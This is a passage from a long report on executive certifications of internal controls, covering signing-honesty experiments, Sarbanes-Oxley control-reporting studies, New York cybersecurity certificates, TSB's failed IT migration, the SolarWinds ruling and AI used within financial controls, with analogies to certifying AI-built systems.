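- Rounding up is a minor form of manipulation. A company could invent a third of its revenue and still report a profit with an ordinary second digit.

Two years is also a short time, given that the American improvement may have faded. The study does not show whether Indian managers went back to rounding once they got used to signing.

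### Experiments on the act of signing

None of these studies can separate the effect of the signature from the effects of the penalties and audits around it. Psychologists have tried to isolate the effect of signing in experiments. The most famous result came from a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman, which reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom.

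In one of its experiments, volunteers solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a tax form. In another, customers of a car insurer reported how far they had driven. Those who signed at the top reported about 10 percent more miles, although a higher figure could raise their premiums. Signing first was meant to remind people of their standards while they could still act on them. Governments and companies liked the idea because moving a signature line costs nothing.

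In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they had failed to find the effect in six new experiments. One of these repeated the original tax-form experiment with more than 1,200 people, compared with about 100 in the original. In 2021 the researchers behind Data Colada, a blog that checks published findings, showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. The recorded mileages were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped, a pattern that real drivers would not produce. The journal retracted the original paper that September.

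The failure provides little evidence about whether a signature is useful, because the main comparison was between two positions on the page. In a larger experiment, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Janis Zickfeld and many colleagues compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath, testing 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a game, reported their income and could keep more by underreporting it. Ten of the oaths raised honest reporting by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved the evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect.

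So the wording of an oath can matter, and experts weren't good at predicting which version would work best. This is a reason to test wording before making it compulsory, as with the Section 302 certificate, whose text companies may not change. Congress and the SEC had no time to do that in the summer of 2002.

The game was also very different from preparing a company's accounts. Participants took the oath once, minutes before they reported, and small sums were at stake. A trial with real taxes, described by Stewart Kettle and colleagues in 2017, was less encouraging. It involved about 627,000 taxpayers in Guatemala, some of whom had to make a declaration of honesty on screen just before filing their returns. The declaration had no effect on the average amount of tax they declared. Many of them filed several times during the trial, which makes their situation a little more like that of an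 officer who signs every quarter, though they did not face a possible twenty-year prison sentence.

All these experiments tested people who knew the true answer and had a reason to misreport it. An officer signing for a large company often doesn't know the answer, and an engineer may not know what he has misunderstood in AI-written code. An oath would therefore probably help only by getting engineers to disclose doubts they already have.

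## How often certified controls turned out to be weak

Certification can help investors only if officers disclose the problems they know of or ought to know of. Thousands of officers sign identical certifications every quarter because the SEC doesn't let them change the wording, so the repetition doesn't prove that they are mere boilerplate.

A better test is whether the officers' published conclusions about the controls change when the controls do. Suppose the clerk who compares the pump maker's sales with the shipping records leaves in March and nobody replaces her. If the officers report the gap in their next filing, investors learn something useful. If they keep reporting effective controls until someone discovers the misplaced $3 million a year later, the earlier reports were of little use.

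Researchers can't observe a company's controls directly, but they can compare what its officers reported during the year with what the full year-end assessment found. After a company restates its accounts, they can also check what it had reported about its controls when it published the wrong figures.

### Warnings before the yearly audit

Larger companies began publishing Section 404 reports in late 2004, about two years after their officers began signing Section 302 certificates. Hermanson and Ye (2009), in *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers with SOX Section 404 Material Weaknesses*, studied 451 companies whose auditors gave an *adverse opinion* that first year, meaning they judged the controls ineffective. Only 27 percent of them had warned investors about any of the problems earlier in the same fiscal year.

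Officers may have failed to give warnings at first because the yearly assessment was new and they did not yet know what auditors would count as a material weakness. If so, warnings should have become more common with practice. *Early Warnings of Internal Control Problems* (Munsif, Raghunandan and Rama, 2012) repeated the study for 2007 and 2008 and found that fewer than half of the companies had given a warning. *Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures* (Belina, 2018) gives the shares as 43 and 41 percent.

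Belina's own study covers 2004 to 2016 and leaves out companies that had reported ineffective controls in either of the previous two years, so it mostly measures new problems. For companies whose auditors test the controls, it counted these yearly reports:

| | Controls ineffective at year end | Controls effective at year end |
|---|---|---|
| Company had reported a weakness earlier in the year | 253 | 325 |
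| Company had reported no weakness earlier in the year | 893 | 27,663 |

Of the 1,146 reports of ineffective controls, 893 (78 percent) came without a warning. The share was almost the same for exempt companies (77 percent).

The right-hand column makes the officers look somewhat better. In 325 cases, a company reported a weakness during the year and fixed it by year-end, as Congress would have wanted. Including those cases, companies disclosed a weakness at some point in 1,471 cases, and in 578 of them (39 percent) they did so before the yearly report. The 27,663 cases in the last cell could include an unknown number of weaknesses that nobody found or reported.

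Some companies may have had an innocent reason for not warning investors earlier. The yearly tests may have been their first chance to find the problem, or the weakness may have arisen in the last few months of the year. Belina doubts that this explains most cases, because poor documentation and a shortage of trained accountants seldom develop quickly, and both were common whether or not a company had given a warning. However, companies that had warned investors reported more problems with separating employees' duties and with the conduct of senior managers, so the weaknesses at the other companies may have been harder to notice.

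Officers' interests also seem to have affected whether companies gave a warning. Hermanson and Ye found that companies were less likely to warn if they later sold shares to raise money, or if the chief executive also chaired the board. They were more likely to warn if they had changed their finance chief or if the audit committee met often. A new finance chief can report an old weakness without admitting that her earlier certificates were wrong.

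### What companies had reported before they restated

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, used restatements to check companies' yearly control reports. When a company reports no weakness, readers can't tell from the report alone whether its controls are good or whether it missed or concealed a serious weakness. The researchers selected companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors they could link to weak controls, then examined the control reports that had accompanied the original, incorrect accounts. Every company in the sample had a weakness, so any report of effective controls was wrong.

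Only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a material weakness during the period when their accounts were wrong, according to Rice and Weber. The other companies and their auditors had reported that the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years studied.

Hindsight probably makes this record look worse than it was. A restatement draws attention to the control that failed, and auditors treat the restatement as a sign of a material weakness. Some managers may have reasonably but wrongly judged the same control effective a year earlier. Even so, investors relying on the reports would have had no warning at about two-thirds of these companies.

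Rice and Weber also compared the companies that had reported their weaknesses with those that hadn't:

| More likely to stay silent | More likely to report the weakness |
|---|---|
| Companies that needed outside capital | Companies in poor financial health |
| Larger companies | Companies with earlier restatements or control problems |
| Companies that paid their auditor more for work other than the audit | Companies whose auditors put in more effort |
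| Clients of the largest audit firms | Companies that had recently changed auditors or managers |

The findings on the need for capital and on new managers match the pattern in the quarterly warnings, and suggest that companies with similar weaknesses made different statements depending on what they had to lose. The effect of size is harder to interpret, since a large company's weaknesses may also be harder to find.

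Rice and Weber acknowledge that the result for the largest audit firms is the least secure. An auditor who finds a weakness early may prevent the error that would have caused a restatement, which would keep the company out of the sample. An audit firm could do this for most of its clients and still look bad in a study that covers only the others.

*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* (Chan, Lee and Seow, 2008) found a similar pattern. It compared 56 companies that had to correct their first control reports, changing the 2004 verdict from effective to ineffective, with 344 that had reported weaknesses from the start. The 56 companies tended to be larger, to use a Big Four auditor and to pay a higher share of their auditor's fees for non-audit services. Their audit committees met less often.

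### Weaknesses reported after an error

The pump maker had a material weakness from the day the clerk left, even if its staff recorded every sale correctly for the next six months. If managers and auditors were good at finding such gaps, we would expect many adverse opinions to go to companies with no known errors in their accounts.

Compliance Week reported a review of 360 findings of material weakness from the first year of control reporting. About 80 percent of the companies had already restated their accounts or had to make a material correction at the end of the year. In these cases the control report mostly explained an error that someone had already found.

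The problem seems to have lasted. In her 2015 speech *Current Issues, Trends, and Open Questions In Audits of Internal Control*, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel said SEC staff had expressed surprise that managers rarely seemed to identify a material weakness unless there had been a material misstatement. She had also heard that auditors found it hard to persuade a client that it had a weakness when nothing had yet gone wrong.

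More than 76 percent of companies with audited controls that announced a restatement in 2014 still received a favorable opinion on their controls that year. Some may have fixed their controls before the year ended, which would make the opinion correct. Franzel thought the figure also suggested that some weaknesses had gone undisclosed.

Franzel counted 33 cases for 2013 in which auditors withdrew a favorable opinion and issued an adverse one, up from 22 for 2011. Some of these reversals came during or after a PCAOB inspection. An auditor usually has to withdraw a mistaken opinion only until the next year's opinion replaces it, so the count leaves out mistakes discovered later.

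### The 659 restatements

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, asked what happened after a restatement to companies that had reported their weaknesses and to those that hadn't. The study covers 659 companies that filed restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. The journal's publisher gave the counts in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*:

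- 134 companies had reported material weaknesses before they restated.
- 314 had not, but acknowledged weaknesses when they restated.
- The other 211 had reported none beforehand and didn't explicitly acknowledge any at the restatement.

So 134 of 659 companies, or 20 percent, had given a warning. Some of the 211 that never admitted a weakness may have had nothing to warn about, because a careless employee can make a material error even under reasonable controls. Without those 211, the share is 134 of 448, or 30 percent. That is close to Rice and Weber's 32.4 percent, as expected, since the studies cover overlapping periods.

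The 30 percent depends on companies' own admissions, so it would be too high if many of the 211 had weaknesses they never acknowledged. A more recent sample suggests that a similar share of companies still don't blame their controls. GAO looked at 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 and found that 67 companies cited ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 68 percent in the older study. They included 41 of the 56 exempt companies and 26 of the 44 with audited controls. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all companies.

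Neither 20 nor 30 percent measures how reliable control reports are in general, because a company enters these studies only if it restates. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a material weakness. Fifty report it and start fixing it, and only 5 of those later restate. The other 50 report effective controls, and 12 of them later restate. Three rates then describe the same companies:

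| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of restating companies with weaknesses had given a warning? | 5 ÷ (5 + 12) | 29 percent |
| What share of all companies with weaknesses reported them? | 50 ÷ 100 | 50 percent |
| What share of reports of effective controls were wrong? | 50 ÷ 950 | 5 percent |

The studies measure something like the 29 percent. An investor choosing among companies with favorable reports would care more about the 5 percent, but nobody can calculate that figure without knowing how many weaknesses never led to a restatement. The real figure could be higher or lower, since some errors also remain undiscovered.

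### The penalty on candor

Rice, Weber and Wu expected that companies might suffer for failing to report a weakness. They compared what happened to the two groups after their restatements, adjusting for the size of the error, how long it lasted and how the share price reacted. They found no evidence that silent companies were more likely to face penalties. Companies that had given a warning generally fared worse, according to the American Accounting Association:

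- SEC enforcement action was about 6 percent more likely.
- A class action lawsuit was 5 to 10 percent more likely.
- The departure of the chief executive or finance chief within a year was 15 to 26 percent more likely.
- A change of auditor was 6 to 9 percent more likely.

The result held when the researchers looked only at companies with evidence of intentional misstatement, where one might expect the SEC to be toughest on a failure to report weak controls.

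Their explanation is that executives who warn early can't later plead ignorance. If the pump maker's finance chief reports in February that nobody is checking large sales against the shipping records, and the company restates in October, shareholders' lawyers can use her report to show that she knew the figures might be wrong. Had she reported effective controls, she could claim that she didn't know. Paragraph 4 of the Section 302 certificate is supposed to make that claim harder, but this study suggests that ignorance remained a useful defense in practice.

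Other explanations are possible. The companies that gave warnings may have had worse controls in ways the adjustments didn't capture. A board that insists on disclosing a weakness may also be quicker to replace the people responsible, so some of the departures could be good management. Belina, who studied yearly control reports instead of restatements, found that finance chiefs were equally likely to leave whether or not the company had warned of the weakness earlier in the year. At companies with audited controls, though, shareholders were more likely to vote against the auditor when there had been no warning.

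The study also doesn't show that an officer does better overall by staying silent, because it covers only companies that restated, and disclosing a weakness may help a company avoid a restatement. Suppose a silent company has a 20 percent chance of restating and, if it restates, a 40 percent chance of being sued. Its risk of restating and being sued is 8 percent (0.2 × 0.4). If disclosure leads the company to fix the weakness and halves the chance of a restatement, that risk falls to 5 percent, even if the chance of a lawsuit after a restatement rises to 50 percent (0.1 × 0.5). These numbers are invented, and they leave out the immediate fall in share price that tends to follow a disclosure, which may matter more to an officer who expects to leave soon.

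A law firm's comment in Global Compliance News warned companies not to treat the study as a guide to what they should disclose. The SEC would probably act against individuals if it found that they had deliberately withheld a known weakness. That risk deters an officer who knows about the weakness much more than one who has avoided looking.

Rice, Weber and Wu call for stricter enforcement but concede that it would be difficult because control reports involve so much judgment. Coates and Srinivasan say the result may be a perverse incentive to hide weaknesses until a restatement reveals them.

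An AI laboratory would presumably have a similar incentive to keep quiet about parts of a system that nobody understands. If engineers disclose such a part and it later causes harm, their disclosure may be the best evidence against the laboratory. A rule calling for these disclosures might therefore have to protect people who make them in time. The engineers' own uncertainty would make silence even easier to excuse than in accounting, where an investigator can at least establish whether anyone compared the sales with the shipping records.

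### Why adverse opinions became rarer

Coates and Srinivasan report that adverse auditor opinions fell from 16.9 percent of companies with audited controls in 2005 to 2.4 percent in 2010. Audit Analytics reports a smaller fall over the same period, from 12.5 percent to 3.5 percent, and Franzel's figure for 2010 is 3.4 percent. Either companies improved their controls, or managers and auditors became less likely to report weaknesses.

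The law firm Cooley (2018) suggests that the auditor's involvement imposed some discipline on companies. Restatement figures give this some support. The Journal of Accountancy reports that restatements fell 14 percent in 2006 among companies that had implemented Section 404 and rose 40 percent among those that didn't yet have to comply. The comparison is imperfect because the companies under Section 404 were larger and may already have corrected most of their old errors.

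The main evidence for weaker reporting is Rice and Weber's finding that the share of restating companies that had warned of weak controls fell over time. Better controls alone wouldn't explain this, because the share should have stayed about the same if companies had fewer weaknesses but reported them as reliably as before. But restatements also became less serious on average, and officers may be less likely to notice the weakness behind a small error.

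A rough calculation suggests that weaker reporting is unlikely to explain the whole fall in adverse opinions. Ignoring false alarms, the share of companies with adverse opinions equals the share with weaknesses multiplied by the share of those weaknesses that auditors report. If weaknesses had remained equally common from 2005 to 2010, auditors would have to have become 72 percent less likely to report them by the Audit Analytics figures (1 − 3.5 ÷ 12.5), or 86 percent less likely by Coates and Srinivasan's. The looser audit standard of 2007 can't explain the early decline either, because adverse opinions had already fallen from 15.8 percent in 2004 to 9.7 percent in 2006. Controls probably improved, while some weaknesses also went unreported.

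Evidence from after 2010 strengthens the suspicion that some weak controls went unreported. In 2010, PCAOB inspectors began to concentrate on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. They found deficiencies in 16 percent of the control audits they inspected at the four largest firms in 2010, and in 36 percent in 2013. Over roughly the same period, the rate of adverse opinions rose from 3.4 percent to 6.0 percent. Franzel suggested the inspections as a possible cause, along with the new version of the COSO framework and companies that received adverse opinions year after year. If the inspections caused the rise, auditors had been approving some weak controls when the adverse rate was at its lowest.

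The share of audited companies with ineffective controls has never returned to its early peak. Audit Analytics found that it stayed between about 4 and 7 percent for most of the following decade, then reached 7.6 percent in fiscal 2022, the highest since 2007. In its latest review, 3.8 percent of the largest companies reported ineffective controls in fiscal 2025, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it leaves out mid-sized companies.

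The figures for small companies are very different. Among those that file only management's own assessment, the share reporting ineffective controls rose from 26.0 percent in 2007 to 42.7 percent in 2021. In fiscal 2025 it was 37.3 percent for the smallest category of filers. Managers at these companies are evidently willing to report that their own controls are ineffective, perhaps because a company with three accountants would find it hard to claim that its staff check one another's work.

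Part of the 2021 peak came from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money from investors to buy a private business. In April 2021 the SEC issued guidance that led many SPACs to restate how they had accounted for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. The share of SPACs reporting ineffective controls then rose above 70 percent in most cases, according to Audit Analytics. Moss Adams' *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses* (2025) also attributes much of that year's rise to SPACs. Officers at these companies changed their assessment of controls after the regulator pointed out the error, so their earlier reports were little help to investors.

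The rate for all companies has fallen for two years in a row, but mostly because companies with weak controls stopped filing rather than because they fixed them. In fiscal 2025, 76 percent of management reports of ineffective controls came from companies that had also reported ineffective controls the year before, the highest share in twenty years. The most common reason, cited in 83.6 percent of the reports, was too few accounting staff or too little training. These reports may be accurate, since a company that remains short of trained accounting staff still has the weakness. But disclosing the weakness every year has evidently not been enough to make many of these companies fix it.

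## Executive certificates about software and cybersecurity

A computer system is harder to check than a stock of pumps, because it can pass every test and then fail under untested conditions. Executives have still signed statements about such systems, sometimes for a regulator and sometimes for their own board. The statements below are a closer precedent for the AI proposal than a certificate about accounts because they concern technology, although none of them required anyone to understand the system.

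### New York's yearly certificate

The New York State Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. In the introduction to its 2017 cybersecurity regulation, it wrote that senior managers must take the issue seriously, be responsible for their company's program and confirm compliance every year. The first certificates were due in February 2018, according to the original text reproduced by Proteus Cyber.

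At first a company could certify only if it had complied with every requirement that applied to it. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that any lapse ruled out a certificate, even a minor one that the company fixed quickly. If an insurer discovered in March that one contractor could log in with only a password, and fixed this the same afternoon, its officers still could not truthfully certify compliance for that year. The rule gave them no other form to file, so they had to either miss a required filing or sign something untrue.

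The department changed this in an amendment that took effect on 1 November 2023, according to ComplianceForge's *NY DFS 23 NYCRR 500 Compliance*. By 15 April each year, a company must now file either a certification that it "materially" complied with the regulation during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment that it did not. In the acknowledgment, the company must identify every section it failed to comply with, describe how serious the failure was, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has done so.

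The company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer (CISO) must both sign, according to the text in myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*. At a company without a CISO, the senior officer responsible for cybersecurity signs instead. The second signature should add some expertise, since a chief executive may know little about network security, but at many small firms it adds nothing because one person holds both jobs. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a notice from an association of insurance agents, tells members that such a person signs in both spaces.

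The company must base the certificate on data and documents that demonstrate compliance, and must keep those records for five years. It doesn't send them to the department with the signed form, as JD Supra noted when the first certificates were due, so the department sees them only if it asks.

This differs from the Section 302 certificate, which an officer can sign truthfully while reporting that the controls don't work. In New York the certificate is a claim that the company complied, so the department can tell from which document a company filed whether it claims compliance. However, a company that files an acknowledgment gives its regulator a list of its own violations. Companies that disclosed weak controls before a restatement generally fared worse than those that didn't, and officers in New York may fear the same.

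They also have some reason to fear signing a false certificate. Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* warns that the department can act on a false statement as well as the underlying violation, and that the signer could be personally liable. In April 2021 the department fined National Securities, a brokerage, $3 million after finding that it had failed to report breaches and had certified its compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. A month later two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, agreed to pay $1.8 million in a case that included a similar false certificate for 2018.

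In both cases the companies paid, not the people who signed. Both investigations followed attacks on employees' email accounts, so the false certificates came to light much as false control reports do after a restatement. Companies that have not been attacked may have filed equally false certificates.

The department could prove its case because the regulation names a specific safeguard that a company either has or doesn't have. A certificate that staff understand an AI-built system would be much harder to disprove, unless it also named something an investigator could check. This is an inference from these two cases, neither of which involved AI.

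### The government's secure-software form

In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software and used it to enter the networks of US government agencies. Partly in response, President Joe Biden issued an executive order in May 2021 on the security of software that the government buys. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology then published guidance on developing software securely. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in 2022 and 2023 to obtain a statement from each supplier that it had followed the guidance.

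The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed it to attest, among other things, that the supplier developed its software in protected environments, tracked where its code came from and used automated tools or similar methods to look for vulnerabilities. A supplier that couldn't attest to one of the practices could tell the agency which one and submit a plan for adopting it.

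These were claims about process, so a supplier could scan all its code, sign the form honestly and still sell software with a serious flaw the scanner missed. Tracing the origin of a piece of code would show that an AI model had written it, but not whether any of the supplier's engineers could explain it.

OMB withdrew the requirement in a memorandum on 23 January 2026. OMB's director, Russell Vought, wrote that the policy had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also faulted the policy for not addressing insecure hardware and for keeping agencies from developing their own requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

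Steve Lipner, who runs the software security industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that the group had not found the form especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security program would keep most of the necessary records anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's guidance.

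If Lipner is right, agencies learned little from the form about well-run suppliers, and its value depended mostly on whether it made badly run ones improve. It is fair to call that effect "unproven". Agencies had the approved form for less than two years, very little time to find out whether suppliers that signed it then wrote safer software. Researchers still disagree about the effect of the Section 302 certificate, which has been in force for more than two decades. But the same lack of evidence means that OMB couldn't show the form had failed.

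Agencies may still choose to use the form. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. An agency that buys air traffic control software can now ask different questions from one that buys a payroll program, which seems sensible. But a supplier with twenty government customers may have to answer twenty sets of questions. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government.

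### TSB's failed migration

The British bank TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept using Lloyds' computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and operate it with the help of 85 outside suppliers.

TSB moved most of its services over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The customer data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the disruption reached all 550 branches. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The bank did not resolve the problems until December.

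The *Final Notice* (2023) on Carlos Abarca, issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main bank regulators, describes the written assurances that came before the move. Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS.

In TSB's assurance process, executives answered questions about each part of the project and stored the evidence in a virtual data room. Each then signed an attestation that their part of the bank was ready. These were identical except for an extra paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's. The attestations went to the board in a 972-page memorandum.

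That extra paragraph was the last of several written assurances in April 2018:

| From and to | What the writer claimed | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| Four critical suppliers to SABIS, 4 to 10 April | They were ready | All but one mentioned unfinished tasks or tests |
| SABIS to Abarca, 5 April | It felt "comfortable" that the remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern | Some tests were unfinished, and one supplier had not yet replied |
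| Abarca to the board, 17 April | SABIS "is prepared," and its confirmation "can be relied upon" | The paragraph mentioned no open tests or caveats |

The suppliers mentioned caveats, SABIS weakened them to an expectation that all would be well, and the paragraph that reached the board had none. This did not require anyone to lie, and the regulator made no finding that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless.

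The assurances lacked several things that would have made them useful. First, they contained few facts. The regulator described them as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" rather than statements about work SABIS and its suppliers had completed. SABIS's remaining tests finished on 17 April, the day Abarca signed, so he could have asked for a new letter with the results, but he didn't.

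The board also never received the documents supporting the assurance. SABIS did not pass on its suppliers' confirmations at the time. Its own letter was in the data room but not in the board's papers, so a director who wanted to know why SABIS was "prepared" would have had to look for the letter there.

No one at TSB had checked the claims either. Abarca relied on the suppliers' confirmations without verifying whether SABIS had examined them critically. TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, including the mobile app and cash machines, and had trouble with all of them, but it didn't formally reassess SABIS as a result. The bank's chief risk officer had warned the board in October 2017 that TSB still couldn't understand the full risk of SABIS's services.

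Finally, it isn't clear what "ready" meant. IBM, which TSB brought in to help after the failure, reported that it had seen no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live, according to Computer Weekly. Without such criteria, an executive can attest in good faith that a system is ready and mean only that he expects it to work.

More careful letters might not have stopped the move. TSB pointed out that its board had other evidence, including nine successful rehearsals and early moves and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. Still, the regulator found that the board had relied on Abarca for assurance about SABIS in particular. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB hired to investigate, concluded that neither the platform nor SABIS had been ready, and that the board had failed to raise some "common sense challenges," as quoted in Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration,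 report finds*.

In April 2023 the regulator fined Abarca £116,600, 15 percent of his income in the year before the failure. He settled early and paid £81,620. TSB had agreed to pay its two regulators £48.65 million the previous December, according to FX News Group's *UK regulator fines former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*.

The legal standard was different from the one for the Section 906 certificate. British rules require a senior manager at a bank to take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business complies with regulation. The Prudential Regulation Authority therefore only had to show that Abarca had done too little to find out whether the platform would fail, not that he knew it would.

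Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action* advises senior managers to attach the confirmations behind any assurance and verify what other people have told them. That would have helped the directors notice the caveats, but judging how serious the caveats were would still have required technical knowledge that most directors lack. In its separate notice to TSB, quoted by Freshfields, the regulator observed that managers with specialist expertise that the board doesn't share need to take particular care over which decisions are theirs to make.

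Abarca's expertise did not protect TSB. He had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined the bank and presumably understood the supplier better than anyone else on the executive team, which may have made him more willing to trust it. Similarly, the engineers who know an AI-built system best may be the ones who built it with the AI, and they may find it just as hard to doubt. This comparison is an inference, since the regulator did not attribute Abarca's failings to his earlier job.

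### The SolarWinds ruling

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in autumn 2023 over the 2020 attack. One of its claims tested whether the law on company accounts already covers cybersecurity. If so, officers who certify controls over their accounts might also be vouching for much of their company's security.

US law has required companies to maintain accounting controls since 1977, partly to ensure that people use company assets only as management has authorized. The SEC argued that computer systems are also assets, so a company that let attackers in had failed to maintain these controls, as Radical Compliance's *SEC Lawsuit Against SolarWinds Gutted* explains.

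Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan rejected this on 18 July 2024. He held that the provision covers controls meant to ensure the "accuracy and completeness of the financial information" behind a company's reports, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Experts React to Court Decision in the SEC’s SolarWinds Enforcement Action*. At the pump maker, the provision would probably still cover a control that stops outsiders from changing the sales ledger, but it would not cover one that stops them from stealing designs for a new pump.

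The SEC also claimed that SolarWinds had poor disclosure controls, but that claim failed too (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). SolarWinds had a procedure for ranking security incidents and escalating the serious ones. Its staff had ranked two incidents too low, but the judge did not accept that these mistakes showed the procedure itself was inadequate.

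Brown had signed sub-certifications for the executives who certified the company's filings. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*, the judge dismissed the claims about these sub-certifications as "logically unsustainable." He had already found that the risk warnings in the filings were not misleading, so the SEC could not fault Brown for supporting them.

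According to A&O Shearman's *Judge Dismisses Most Of SEC’s Suit Against An IT Management Software Company*, the surviving claims concerned a statement about security practices that SolarWinds had published on its website for customers. No law had required the company to publish it. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that the judge dismissed claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because the statements in them were "puffery," meaning praise too vague for an investor to rely on. So a specific, voluntary statement exposed the company to more legal risk than either its general boasts or its security chief's signed forms did. Companies may therefore make their voluntary statements vaguer.

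No court decided whether the website statement was false. The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but the SEC dropped the case in November. It didn't explain why, according to Password Protected's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

The ruling comes from one trial court and doesn't bind other judges. It interprets the 1977 provision, not Sections 302 or 404, although all three concern controls over financial information. If other courts agree with it, an AI laboratory that went public would not be vouching for its AI-built systems just by certifying its accounting controls. Those controls would cover a model that calculates revenue, but not one that the laboratory sells to customers. A regulator who wanted a signed statement about the model it sells would probably need a separate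 rule, as New York has for cybersecurity. No court has considered this application to AI.

### AI inside the controls that officers certify

Companies are also starting to use AI in the controls over their accounts. Financial Executives International, a professional association, warns that companies are adding AI tools to financial reporting without established ways to decide which ones fall under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or to check their output. The Section 302 certificate doesn't mention AI, so an officer signs the same words whether a clerk or an AI model compares the sales with the shipping records.

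The most detailed guidance is COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026). It defines a company as relying on AI when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control works. Suppose the pump maker's AI matches sales to shipping records. The company is relying on the AI if a manager approves the matches after looking only at its output, but not if she repeats the comparison herself, for every sale or for a sample.

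A company that relies on AI has to meet the usual standard of evidence for financial controls. According to COSO, this evidence includes a record of the AI's instructions, settings and model version; a reason for the sample size; and an account of how staff resolved exceptions. COSO also calls for each AI tool to have a named owner with authority to change it. The person who configures the tool should not also approve its output.

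These records matter because generative AI lacks the main advantage of an ordinary automated control, which is that it works the same way until someone changes it. A generative model can treat similar cases differently, and its vendor may update it without the company noticing. COSO advises treating the output as a claim that needs evidence.

An invented example shows how much evidence that could take. Suppose the AI wrongly approves one sale in 100, and a tester checks 25 of the approved sales. The chance that all 25 are correct is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent, so the tester will usually find no errors. She would have to check about 300 sales to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The same arithmetic applies to a careless clerk, but the tester may have to repeat the work each time the model changes, and with 40,000 sales a year, a 1 percent error rate means 400 wrong approvals.

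In one of COSO's examples, an accounting team uses AI to estimate expenses from past invoices. A supplier switches from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI doesn't detect the change, and the accounts omit a month's expense. Staff find the omission through a separate control, their usual month-end review of unexpected differences, without needing to know how the model works. The company then has the controller review the AI's logic and adds automatic alerts for changed billing patterns.

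COSO treats opaque reasoning as a risk, but mostly responds to it with records, tests and review. It says a company should keep enough information to explain an output as fully as the control requires, and that the people who operate controls should be competent to recognize errors, though they don't have to be able to explain the model. When a company changes a model, its instructions or its settings, COSO wants documented approval and an independent check, which may be automated. An officer with good evidence could therefore certify controls that AI runs and software checks, even if no one in the company can explain how the model reaches its answers.

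COSO also suggests that the definition of a failed control may have to change. Because generative AI will always make some errors, companies might set acceptable ranges for accuracy, bias and data leakage, and treat a control as working while it stays within them. This seems realistic, but managers would choose the ranges, and a manager who wants to report effective controls could set generous ones.

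US regulators have so far offered advice rather than rules. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Cautions Companies on Risks AI Poses to Financial Reporting* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Anita Doutt, an SEC accounting official, called the ability to retrace an AI algorithm's steps a key safeguard. Her advice comes closer to requiring an explanation than COSO's guidance does, although a log of steps may not explain why a model took them. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Christina Ho, a member of the PCAOB, said her agency had fallen behind on AI and auditors needed clear guidance.

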